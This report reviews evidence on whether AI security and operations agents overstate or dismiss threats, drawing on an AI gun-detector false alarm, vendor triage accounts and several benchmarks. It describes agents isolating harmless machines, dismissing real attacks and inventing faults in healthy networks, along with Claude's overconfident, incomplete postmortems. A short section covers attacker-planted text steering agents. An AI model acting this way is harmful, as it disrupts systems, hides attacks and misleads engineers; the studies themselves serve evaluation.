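| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
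| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The district's rules called for no further action once the reviewers had cancelled the alert. But Allen, the student, told The Baltimore Banner that several officers pointed their guns at him, then handcuffed him. They found a crisp packet when they searched him.

The Baltimore Banner reported the findings of an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone who zooms in on a phone screen can overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed that message only after police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended that the district review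 how many people need such alerts.

Accounts differ on what triggered the detector. A company spokesperson blamed problems with the image, including the lighting on the crisp packet. The inspector general concluded that the system had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet. Allen's grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The investigators found no bias in the software, which they said does not consider race. That finding does not answer the grandfather's other question, whether the principal would have called the police about a white student.

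School officials said the system had worked as intended. In a narrow sense they were right, because the software flagged the image for human review and the reviewers rejected the alert within two minutes. The staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. It is still worth checking each image quickly, since a missed gun could lead to deaths, but sending armed officers to confront a teenager requires much stronger evidence.

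By the time the principal called, the evidence was weaker than it had been at 7:04. Suppose that 1% of alerts show a real gun, and that reviewers correctly cancel 95% of false alerts but also wrongly cancel 5% of real ones. The probability that a cancelled alert shows a real gun is then

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.05%, or about 1 in 1,900.

The reviewers' decision would thus have cut the probability to about a nineteenth of its starting value. Meanwhile, the description became more alarming. The software had flagged an object for review, but the officers went looking for a suspicious person with a weapon. AI assistants could cause the same sequence of events in a security team if they sent their first impressions to many people and their corrections were less prominent.

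A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Staff moved students while officers searched the building, and the officers found no weapon. In Omnilert's favor, a county councilman said the school district and the police had shared examples in which the system helped prevent bad outcomes, but the public statement gives no details.

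### Accounts of useful service

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), one of the most detailed accounts of an assistant helping with live incidents, describes an agent that the Kiro team runs on its own services. At 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm reported that responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It reported that the problem affected customers, narrowed the cause to a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and recommended a next step with supporting evidence. The engineer on duty read the report and decided what to do.

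The agent was impressively fast, but it left two possible causes open. Somarouthu calls the diagnosis "defensible", a more modest claim than "correct". Giving two possibilities is often better than guessing confidently at one, because the engineer can see what remains to be checked.

A week earlier, the agent had shown that a problem was narrower than it looked. After an alarm on another model, the whole model seemed to be short of capacity. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. The affected service's other groups had no errors, which was evidence against a wider response. A check of the remaining explanation, uneven limits on how much traffic each group could handle, exposed a hidden bug in other software that the service relied on.

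Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and the team can put controls on the rest. This is encouraging, but the number of calls is a poor measure of risk because a single call can delete an environment. The agent's read-only access to the AWS accounts it investigates is a better reason for confidence, because engineers can enforce that limit whatever the model recommends. The same brand of tool was involved in a reported deletion and is also used in a cautious triage system, which suggests that permissions matter at least as much as the model.

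The team has also tried to reduce unnecessary escalation. When ten agents detect the same incident, a shared record ensures that they file one request for help instead of ten. For ambiguous judgements, the system queries models from three companies and gathers more evidence if their answers differ. This is sensible, though models that agree may all be making the same mistake.

The agent also carries lessons from engineers' corrections into every future session, but the software that collects these lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. A bad lesson stored this way could mislead many later investigations. Somarouthu works on the product and published the account on its website, so the choice of successful examples is not neutral, even though the post admits some failures.

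Palcuie gives a more mixed account of Anthropic's experience with its own model, Claude. On New Year's Eve, a rise in server errors looked like an ordinary software bug. Claude traced the errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images and found about 200 accounts sending them. It then found that these accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000, most of which had never sent a request. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because "this is fraud".

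Without the assistant's warning, Palcuie would have filed a bug for another team and not called in the staff who deal with account abuse. The assistant raised the assessed severity of the incident, and Palcuie says it was right to. A rule that assistants should always prefer the mildest explanation would have suppressed a useful warning.

Claude did much worse on a recurring type of outage. A language model keeps intermediate results in a cache (a temporary store) so that it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new piece of text. If servers lose the cache, they must suddenly reprocess many conversations. On Palcuie's graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and recommended adding servers, when engineers needed to find out why the cache had failed.

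Palcuie corrected this six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's standing instructions fixed the mistake for that situation, but Palcuie expects similar mistakes in many others. Palcuie warns that a new colleague would be persuaded by the explanation immediately. The error is an unnecessary remedy based on a wrong diagnosis. It provides little evidence about whether assistants overstate severity, because the outage was real. Adding servers is fairly easy to reverse, so the main losses would be money and time spent on the wrong problem.

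Palcuie says Claude also tends to be overconfident. It may announce that it has found the root cause when it has found three possible causes. In postmortems it is "very jumpy" about causes and can write a readable, convincing story that leaves out much of what went wrong. Anthropic's engineers now tell it to insert a reminder for a human wherever it is unsure, and they don't treat the document as official until someone has resolved every reminder. Palcuie says Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents. These criticisms are more credible than the praise because Palcuie works for Anthropic, which sells Claude.

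Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a more routine success. An engineer learned at 10 p.m. that about 44 automated tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. Problems like this suit an assistant because engineers can easily check its answer, and a wrong answer is unlikely to harm customers.

### Missing cases and missing counts

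There appears to be no well-documented public case in which a language model overstated the severity of a cyberattack while a team was responding to it. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because an assistant that wakes an engineer over a harmless login is unlikely to make the news. Missed attacks are also hard to see, because somebody would have to discover the attack, trace it back to the alert that the assistant dismissed, and publish the finding. Outages and data exposures are much more visible, so news reports are more likely to cover cases in which an agent or its advice broke something.

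The documented cases also come without a count of uneventful uses. Suppose two companies each suffer one destructive error by an agent in a year, one after 200 uses and the other after 2 million. The headlines would look the same, although the first company's error rate would be 10,000 times higher. Somarouthu gives a rare indication of the total, mentioning hundreds of corrections and thousands of completed runs. But the team stores each correction only once, so a repeated mistake may count once, and a correction might fix a trivial detail or a badly wrong diagnosis, so we cannot turn these figures into a rate of false alarms or missed problems.

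Companies control most of the evidence about their own incidents. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem on the Cost Explorer outage, but its public reply contains no timeline, list of commands or record of the agent's reasoning. The critical account comes from employees whom the Financial Times did not name, so readers cannot question them. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, notes that Amazon published two rebuttals of the newspaper in three weeks. Quinn reads this as a sign of a company "coping", but two mistakes by the newspaper would also explain it.

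Some reports on these cases repeat others, so counting articles or database entries would overstate the number of independent sources and make thin evidence look stronger. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists five reports on the Cost Explorer outage: three news articles that retell the Financial Times story, Amazon's reply and a blog post. The database's description records the dispute, but its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause. For the Meta case, the database's *Incident 1471* (2026) lists only one article, from The Verge, which credits The Information.

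Even a complete record of one incident would not show what would have happened without the AI tool. The engineer at Amazon might have read the same outdated wiki and made the same mistake. An experiment on how people follow advice can compare responders with and without an assistant, and a controlled test of a repair agent can include healthy systems, where the right action is to do nothing.

The Baltimore record is the most complete of the four because a public body runs the schools and an outside inspector investigated. It includes a timeline to the minute, the reason the principal missed the cancellation, and a rough estimate of the share of alerts that needed the police. With comparable records from companies, we would know much more about how often their assistants overstate or dismiss a danger.

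## Do security agents overreact to threats or dismiss them?

Researchers have found evidence that security agents both overreact to threats and dismiss them. In a simulated break-in, agents that could isolate machines and reset accounts often did so to harmless targets as well as compromised ones. When other researchers asked agents only to close or escalate alerts, several agents closed a third or more of the real attacks. These results conflict less than the headline figures suggest, because the agents had different powers and evidence, and the researchers counted different mistakes.

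### Agents that can contain an attack

The clearest evidence of overreaction comes from a simulator that Barnes (2026) describes in *OpenSec*. In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, logs in with a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to copy it out. A language model plays the attacker but can choose only moves that a fixed script allows. The defending agent gets 15 steps, and can use each one to search logs, read an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account or submit a report. The attacker keeps advancing until the agent stops it.

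Barnes scored what each agent did, not what it wrote in its report. In January 2026, four leading models of the time each played 40 episodes:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with at least one wrong containment | Evidence-gated action rate | Time to first containment (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
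| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions for which the agent had already fetched trusted evidence about the target. If an agent blocks a domain because a suspicious email mentions it, without looking the domain up in a reliable log, the action lowers the rate even if the domain is the attacker's. Time to first containment is the step at which the agent first contained anything, so a higher number means it investigated for longer.

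On average, GPT-5.2 acted at about step 4, before the attacker had moved to a second machine. Acting this early can help in a real break-in, but in 33 of the 40 episodes the model also acted against at least one harmless target.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much more careful, partly because it often did nothing. It contained something in 25 episodes and hit a harmless target in 18 of them, or 72%. The share was 70% for DeepSeek 3.2, 77% for Gemini 3 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2, so the models differed much less once they acted. Claude also waited more than twice as long as GPT-5.2 but did little more checking, with an evidence-gated action rate less than two percentage points higher.

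In the other 15 episodes, Claude contained nothing while a real attack was under way. Barnes describes its behaviour as partly calibrated and chose not to penalise missed containment in the scoring, but a team under attack would count these episodes as failures.

The 82.5% figure makes GPT-5.2 look worse than a count of its actions would, because a single wrong action counts the whole episode against it. All four models made more than two correct containments for each wrong one, and Barnes reports that they always identified the real threat when they acted. A typical agent might isolate the compromised laptop and also a server that the attacker had never touched, which is an overreaction to a real attack rather than a false alarm.

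Barnes awards one point for a correct containment and deducts half a point for a wrong one, up to a limit. Under this scoring, an agent should expect to gain points from a containment if it has more than a one-third chance of being correct. GPT-5.2 earned a higher total score than Claude (3.07 against 2.37), even though Barnes rates it as the least calibrated of the four. Barnes warns that the total score is not enough to judge whether an agent is ready for use.

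The experiment has other limits. Every episode contains an attack, so the results do not show how often an agent would contain something on a healthy network, where a SOC's agent would spend most of its time. The agent's instructions list every containment tool with examples of how to call it, which may have suggested that containment was the expected response. No human analysts played the episodes, so we do not know whether an experienced analyst would make a wrong containment in fewer than the agent's 45%.

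The margins of error are also wide, because each model was tested on only forty episodes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 60% for Claude's rate of wrong containment and from 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2's. The difference between those two models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ranking of the two models between them is uncertain. Newer models have since replaced all four.

During development, Barnes noticed that models took containment actions less often when the evidence lacked realistic details about where it came from. Agents may therefore be readier to act in a real network than in a crude test, so the simulator could understate the problem.

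### Agents that close alerts

In October 2026, a test of triage produced the opposite result. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALERT-BENCH, which replays recorded network activity through working alert software. The test used a sample of 1,247 alerts from four days of activity that included a staged attack, and 225 of the alerts were related to the attack. The agent starts with one alert, searches the surrounding records and then dismisses or escalates the alert.

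The researchers compared five designs, all built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest runs up to three searches and then decides. ReAct runs up to five, using each result to choose the next search. Self-Consistency runs the ReAct investigation three times and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine reviews its own decision, and Chain-of-Verification writes and answers checking questions before settling on a decision.

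The simplest design did best but still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, or 40.4%. Self-Consistency missed 54.2% and Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%. False alarms were much rarer. The published scores imply that the simplest design escalated only about one of the 1,022 benign alerts.

Many of the misses followed a search that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as a sign that nothing had happened, although they may have searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Four of the five designs also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissal ends the investigation while an escalation brings in a person who can correct a mistake.

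Empty searches explain only some of the misses. Across all five designs, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that found no records, so almost two-thirds came after the agent had found something. The researchers note that empty searches made little difference to how often the agents dismissed benign alerts. That comparison is weak because the agents dismissed nearly all benign alerts anyway, so the rate had little room to rise.

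Nearly all of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning, in which the attacker sent many automated requests to look for hidden folders and weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Scanning set off 220 alerts, all from two rules that detect web server errors. Only two alerts came from the attacker gaining administrator privileges. Public websites attract scans all the time, and a team could reasonably close a single scanning alert, although in this case a serious intrusion followed.

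None of the benign alerts in the sample came from either web-error rule, so a one-line instruction to escalate every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The agents look poor by comparison, but the sample is also unrepresentative of ordinary work, where harmless faults cause web errors too.

All the attack alerts, including the 91 missed, belonged to one campaign. The simplest design escalated 134 of them, so an analyst would have had many chances to notice the campaign. The result still raises serious concern about how agents investigate, particularly since a redesigned agent with the same model missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts.

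Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counted whole attacks as well as alerts. The study simulates a large company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. Conventional software combines weak signals into alerts, and a language model reads each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the people and devices involved. The model can close an alert that it judges benign with at least 70% confidence, and every other alert goes to an analyst.

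In a two-day run, the conventional software detected 39 of 73 attacks but also raised 32.7 false alarms a day. The model cut the false alarms by about 90%, but it closed every alert about some of the attacks:

| Model | False alarms per day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

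Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 kept 12 attacks and about 44 false alarms from reaching analysts. The team would have been better off without the model if a missed attack does more than about four times the harm of a false alarm, and most missed attacks do far more.

The models dismissed attacks that they had read about accurately. None cited an event that was absent from its evidence, so fabrication was not the cause. When Canale let Gemini 4 investigate with tools, it missed 9 attacks instead of 12 but let through 9.3 false alarms a day instead of 3.3. A difference of three attacks in one run is too small to prove that investigation helps.

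These figures come from simulated attacks and simulated legitimate activity that resembles them, such as emergency work by administrators. The model's error rate depends on how similar Canale made the two. The model also had full authority to close any alert, and Canale missed far fewer attacks after fixed rules limited that authority.

### Better verdicts and reluctant ones

Other tests have produced much more accurate triage. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave agents an alert and a recording of the network traffic around it, and asked whether the alert was real. The test, part of a benchmark called SIABench, draws on two public datasets. In one, 50 of 100 alerts are real, and in the other, 5 of 35. These are the combined results:

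| Model | Real alerts recognised (of 55) | Benign alerts cleared (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, treated 34 of the 80 benign alerts as attacks. GPT-5 treated none of them as attacks, and it wasn't simply dismissing every alert, because it also recognised more of the real attacks. With only 80 benign alerts tested, GPT-5's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. At that rate, a team with 1,000 benign alerts a day would face about 40 false alarms daily.

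The task was also easier than live triage because the agents did not have to find the right evidence. The researchers had already cut the traffic into manageable pieces and supplied the relevant one. Many of the attacks, such as floods of traffic and repeated password guessing, leave plenty of traces. The datasets date from 2017 and 2023, so the models may have seen them in training.

An agent can also avoid both errors by not giving a firm verdict. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) took half an hour of web-server logs from an attack and half an hour from a quiet period. They invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" and had four inexpensive models judge each period 100 times. The models could choose searches from a menu, add one of their own, and answer malicious, benign or uncertain.

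GPT-5-mini recognised the attack all 100 times and called the quiet period uncertain all 100 times. Outright false alarms were rare, as the four models together called the quiet period malicious in only 2 of 400 runs. But an agent that never calls anything benign saves analysts no work, because they still have to examine every alert. If the organisation escalates "uncertain" verdicts, the effect is the same as over-escalation.

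The models' instructions partly explain this caution, because they allowed a firm verdict only when confidence was high. Eilertsen and colleagues prefer an uncertain answer to a wrong one, which is reasonable as long as some alerts still get closed. With the same instructions, Claude 3 Haiku correctly called the quiet period benign in 89 runs and recognised the attack in 94. The experiment covers only one attack and one quiet period, so the repeated runs measure a model's consistency, not how it would handle 100 different alerts.

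Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested several quick models that screen every request to a website and pass suspicious ones to a slower model or a person. These included TypeSafe's Jev and Cloudflare's Clef, which both return a probability instead of a written answer. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it would escalate about 5% of harmless requests, then tested it on seven families of attack that they had not used to set the threshold.

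Jev and Clef escalated at least 97.6% of requests in every attack family, so they dismissed very few threats. They did worse on harmless requests that looked dangerous. The researchers took 62 requests that exploited known flaws and replaced the malicious part with something ordinary, such as a search term. Jev escalated 37% of these harmless copies and Clef 27%, so both models were reacting partly to a request's general appearance. Clef escalated only about 8% of harmless requests from real browsing that resembled attacks.

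The choice of threshold can determine whether a model mainly flags harmless requests or misses attacks. When the researchers allowed only 0.1% of harmless requests through to the slower stage, Clef escalated 68% of one attack family, and Jev's lowest rate fell to 82%. A threshold that suits one website may also fail on another. With a fixed threshold of 50%, Jev would have flagged 91.8% of the harmless requests in an older, artificial dataset. Neither company has disclosed its training data, which may include these well-known attacks, so both models could do worse on new ones.

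### Do models rate alerts as too serious?

*Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 178 alerts from a laboratory network. The models labelled each alert real or false and gave it a low, medium, high or critical priority. They read each alert by itself and could not look anything up. The researchers rated 136 of the alerts low priority and 30 high or critical.

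The published rates give these counts:

| Model | Low-priority alerts rated too high (of 136) | High or critical alerts rated low or medium (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 127 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 117 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 102 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 100 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89 | 14 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 86 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 57 | 19 |

Every model overrated at least 40% of the low-priority alerts. This is the most direct evidence of over-escalation in the usual sense. Olmo 3 caught every serious alert, but mainly because it rated almost every alert serious. Models that overrated fewer alerts tended to miss more of the serious ones. DeepSeek-Reasoner underrated 63% of the serious alerts.

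DeepSeek-Reasoner tended to give low ratings, and it also could not distinguish serious alerts from the others. It gave a high or critical rating to 37% of the alerts that deserved one and to 40% of those that did not. An analyst who used its ratings to decide what to examine first would have done slightly worse than chance. Making such a model more or less cautious would not help much.

The labels are open to dispute. The set contains 104 real alerts, but the researchers gave only 42 a priority above low, so at least 62 of the low-priority alerts recorded a genuine attack technique. A model that rated one of these high disagreed with the researchers, but an experienced analyst might have too, especially without knowing how important the machine was. Lack of context could excuse some of the overrating, but not overrating 127 of 136 alerts, as one model did.

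The language models also compare poorly with older technology. Rieger and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on alerts from the same laboratory to predict only whether each alert was real. It caught 89% of the real alerts and wrongly flagged 13.5% of the false ones. GPT-4.5 Preview, the best-balanced of the language models, caught 93% but wrongly flagged 34%. The classifier had the advantage of training on similar alerts, but a team with years of labelled alerts could train one the same way.

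### Text planted by attackers

An agent that investigates an attack has to read text the attacker wrote, such as a phishing email. An attacker can use that text to make the agent dismiss real threats or overreact to harmless activity. Canale found that planted text led models to close more alerts about real attacks. In tests by Kisielewicz and colleagues, added text cut the share of attacks that one small model escalated from 88% to 23%, but it made other models escalate nearly every harmless request. Attackers could use missed escalations to hide and false ones to exhaust the defenders.

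Text planted by the attacker does not explain most of the overreaction in OpenSec, though every scenario contained such text. Barnes sorted the text into three kinds and measured how often agents acted on each. Even added together, the three rates come to 32% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, less than half of each model's rate of wrong containment.

### What could explain the conflict?

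The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Task | Share of cases that were real | What the agent could do | Models | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes | Respond to a break-in | 100% | Search and contain | GPT-5.2 and three others | Containing harmless targets as well |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Triage alerts | 18% | Search, then dismiss or escalate | GPT-4.1 | Dismissing attacks |
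| Canale | Filter existing alerts | 57% | Close alerts | Gemini 4 and flash-lite | Dismissing attacks |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Judge alerts from supplied traffic | 50% and 14% | Analyse files and give a verdict | GPT-5 and three others | Few errors, except over-escalation by GPT-4o-mini |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Judge a vague alert | 50% | Search logs and give a verdict | GPT-5-mini and three others | Failing to clear benign cases |
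| Kisielewicz and colleagues | Screen web requests | Attacks and harmless requests scored separately | Close or escalate | Jev and Clef | Escalating harmless look-alikes |
| Rieger and colleagues | Rate alerts from their text | 58% | Give a verdict and a priority | Eight models | Mostly rating alerts too high |

The findings conflict partly because the experiments could detect different failures. OpenSec has no episodes without an attack and no penalty for doing nothing, so wrong containment is almost the only failure its headline figures can show. In Canale's experiment, the alarm has already gone off and the model can only silence it, so its most serious possible error is hiding an attack.

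Both results could be true of one organisation. If its triage agent dismissed 40 of 100 attacks, and its response agent disrupted something harmless in 70% of the cases it received, the organisation would overlook 40 attacks and cause needless disruption during 42 of the other 60. An average of the two agents would look balanced, although both were making serious mistakes.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because two studies counted both kinds of error and still got different results. Tsegai and colleagues found mainly dismissals, while Rieger and colleagues found mainly inflated ratings.

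Another possible explanation is the base rate of attacks, but it does not seem to determine which way an agent errs. The results from ALERT-BENCH and OpenSec are consistent with agents learning to dismiss alerts where attacks are rare and to act where they are common, but other results are not. More than half of the alerts in Canale's run were real, yet Gemini 4 still dismissed many attacks. In SIABench, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 36% of benign alerts in the dataset where half of the alerts were real and 53% in the dataset where only 14% were. The agents also judged each case separately, so they had little chance to learn how common attacks were.

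The choice of model matters more. GPT-4o-mini over-escalated in both studies that included it, wrongly flagging 42.5% of the benign alerts in SIABench and 73% in Rieger and colleagues' laboratory, so this looks like a lasting tendency of the model.

GPT-4.1 was not consistent in this way. Rieger and colleagues and Tsegai and colleagues both used the same version of it, on alerts from the same brand of software. In the laboratory study, it missed 30% of the real alerts and wrongly flagged 30% of the benign ones. In ALERT-BENCH, the simplest design missed 40% of the real alerts and wrongly flagged almost none of the benign ones. Some of this difference may come from the benign alerts, since 433 of the 1,022 in ALERT-BENCH recorded nothing worse than a successful login to an email server. Still, a model that tends to raise false alarms in one setting may not do so in another.

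Newer models have not solved the problem. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o-mini on SIABench, but Gemini 4, a much more recent model, still hid 31% of the detected attacks when Canale gave it full authority to close alerts.

The procedure used with a model can also change whether it overreacts to threats or dismisses them. In ALERT-BENCH, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both have GPT-4.1 reconsider its first decision. Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification more often changed escalations into dismissals, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. Both made more mistakes after the review than before. Because the model and the alerts were the same, this is stronger evidence of the procedure's effect than any comparison between studies.

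Models miss more attacks when they have less evidence. Eilertsen and colleagues repeated their experiment without the log searches, giving the models only the alert and a short statistical overview. The four models had recognised the attack in 81% to 100% of runs with the searches, but none recognised it in any of 400 runs without them. Canale removed the records that connect accounts with people and devices. The share of all attacks that reached analysts after flash-lite's triage then fell from 30% to 21%, while the number of false alarms stayed the same.

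Agents differ, however, in how they respond to missing evidence. In Eilertsen and colleagues' test without searches, the models answered "uncertain" 264 times and "benign" 136 times. The agents in ALERT-BENCH usually dismissed an alert when their searches found nothing, while most models in the laboratory study raised the priority when they had only the alert's text. The available answers may explain some of this difference. Eilertsen and colleagues allowed "uncertain", but Rieger and colleagues made the models choose a verdict and a priority. None of these studies varied only the available answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

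A model may also be more likely to act when its instructions list tools for isolating machines, but no study here tested this by giving one model the same incidents with and without those tools. Such an experiment would need to include quiet periods as well as attacks, and to penalise failures to contain the attacks. It should also score the recommended response, because the six triage studies judged only verdicts, priorities or closures. In one example from Eilertsen and colleagues, the model correctly identified an attack and then advised staff to immediately reset the passwords of the affected account and any related ones. The study counted the verdict as correct but did not assess whether the advice was proportionate.

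## Do operations agents find faults that are not there and make outages worse?

Operations agents do report faults in healthy systems. In an experiment on 72 healthy networks, three agents did so in 11% to 24% of the runs they finished. Vaguer complaints raised the combined rate from 17% to as much as 47%. The evidence that agents make outages worse is weaker. In one test, most agents running on one language model left customers worse off than taking no action would have, while most running on another left them better off. All of these agents left nearly every real fault unrepaired.

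### Healthy networks and false tickets

Most tests of operations agents begin with a real fault, so they cannot reveal whether an agent would report a fault in a healthy network. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) includes healthy networks too. Each of its 200 cases has a trouble ticket, the message a user sends to the help desk when something seems broken. In 80 cases the network had a fault and the ticket described it accurately. In another 48 the fault was real, but the ticket blamed a healthy device or gave the wrong cause. In the remaining 72 the ticket reported a fault that did not exist, and the network was healthy.

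The eight networks ran real routing software on simulated hardware. Each agent received the ticket and a map of the network, and could use 22 tools to test connections, inspect settings and run commands. It had 20 turns to decide whether there was a fault and, if so, to name the device, explain the cause and propose a fix. The answer form had a field for whether a fault existed, so an agent could always report that there was none.

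Three agents worked through all the cases three times. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SADE ran on the same model but also had written playbooks for common families of faults. ReAct, a simple loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls, ran on GPT-5. These are the results for the healthy networks, with 216 runs per agent:

| Agent | Runs with an answer | Answers that reported a fault | Runs that correctly found nothing wrong |
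|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 210 | 51 (24%) | 159 (74% of 216) |
| ReAct | 209 | 33 (16%) | 176 (81% of 216) |
| Claude Code | 198 | 21 (11%) | 177 (82% of 216) |

Claude Code looks much better than ReAct in the middle column, but it ran out of turns more often. The two agents correctly cleared almost the same number of networks.

The logs show that the agents failed after disproving the reported symptom, because they kept searching until they found a real but harmless condition that they could present as the cause. For example, an agent sent to check a connection reported as failing might find that it works, notice a rule that deliberately blocks traffic between two offices, and report the rule as the fault.

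SADE raised the most false alarms on the healthy networks, even though it scored highest there when Tseng and colleagues had another language model grade how well each agent supported its reasoning. Its false-alarm rate was more than twice Claude Code's. Both agents use the same model, so SADE's playbooks are the most likely reason for the difference.

The agents did far better when there was a real fault to find. Their average score on accurate tickets was 0.93 out of 1. A completely wrong diagnosis could earn no more than 0.3, so they missed the fault entirely in at most about a tenth of the runs they finished. They still scored 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause, because a stopped program or a missing route leaves evidence that the ticket is wrong.

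The importance of false alarms depends on how many tickets describe real faults. Suppose 20 of 100 tickets do, and an agent finds 19 of them. If it also reports a fault in 17% of the 80 healthy cases (the combined rate for the three agents), about 58% of its reports are right. That is accurate enough to justify an engineer taking a look, but not to let the agent reconfigure a router by itself.

### One complaint in six versions

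Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a ticket matters. Ticket 7071 concerns four computers at a site called Location C. In the original, technical version, users report that their gateway, the device that connects them to the rest of the network, "drops out for a few seconds at random". They give the gateway's address, say they suspect that a connection on a device called router4 is unstable or overloaded, and ask the help desk to confirm the fault. But the connection is stable, and a test from one of the four computers reaches the gateway without losing any data.

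The researchers rewrote this ticket and the 71 others like it in five ways, without changing the networks:

- A certain user with little technical knowledge writes that the router port is "obviously failing" and asks someone to fix or restart it.
- An unsure user writes that something around the router port must be going wrong, "but I don't know what".
- An unsure user without details writes the same message but leaves out the gateway's address and the computers' names.
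- An apologetic novice suggests no cause, reports that the network keeps cutting out, and passes on the gateway's address with an apology for not knowing more.
- A demanding novice gives the same facts as the apologetic one but insists that the site cannot run like this.

The agents attempted each rewritten ticket twice. The table shows how often their answers reported a fault in a healthy network, and how often they ran out of turns:

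| Version | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | All answers | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 24% | 11% | 16% | 17% | 5% |
| Certain user | 20% | 7% | 20% | 16% | 9% |
| Unsure user | 28% | 51% | 32% | 35% | 19% |
| Unsure user without details | 34% | 74% | 45% | 47% | 22% |
| Apologetic novice | 32% | 20% | 39% | 31% | 11% |
| Demanding novice | 27% | 19% | 37% | 28% | 13% |

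A confident tone did not lead the agents to make more false diagnoses. The demanding novice led to slightly fewer than the apologetic one, and the certain user to about as many as the technical ticket. Removing the definite claim raised the rate of false diagnoses from 16% to 35%, and removing the addresses and names raised it further. An agent can test the claim that a particular port is failing, but it cannot rule out every possible fault.

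This is strong evidence that wording matters, because nothing else changed between versions. It is less clear that the user's uncertainty itself causes the harm, because the unsure user also makes a broader claim than the certain one. The unsure user names "something around" the port instead of the port itself, which gives the agent more places to look.

Claude Code accounts for much of the increase. It raised the fewest false alarms on the technical tickets and by far the most on the vaguest ones. On the vaguest tickets it also ran out of turns in 49% of runs, so it correctly found nothing wrong in only about 13%. SADE's false-alarm rate stayed between 20% and 34%. A team could more easily allow for that steady rate than for one that depends on who wrote the ticket.

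Runs that reached no verdict were also expensive. Across the whole study, they made up 9% of runs but accounted for 23% of the $1,525 the researchers spent on the models.

The researchers wrote all the tickets themselves because real ones are hard to obtain. They rewrote only the false tickets, so we don't know whether a vague ticket also makes agents overlook a real fault. An automatic alert usually names a machine and a measurement, so it resembles the technical ticket more than the vague ones. The researchers also didn't score any fixes proposed for healthy networks, so the study shows how often agents invented a fault but not how much harm their fixes would have done.

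### How a needless fix can spread

An agent that can change the system can cause a real fault by trying to fix an imaginary one. Suppose that ten servers share 800 requests a second and each can handle 100, so they are working at 80% of capacity. An agent wrongly decides that three are faulty and restarts all three at once. The other seven can handle only 700 requests a second, so 100 fail every second.

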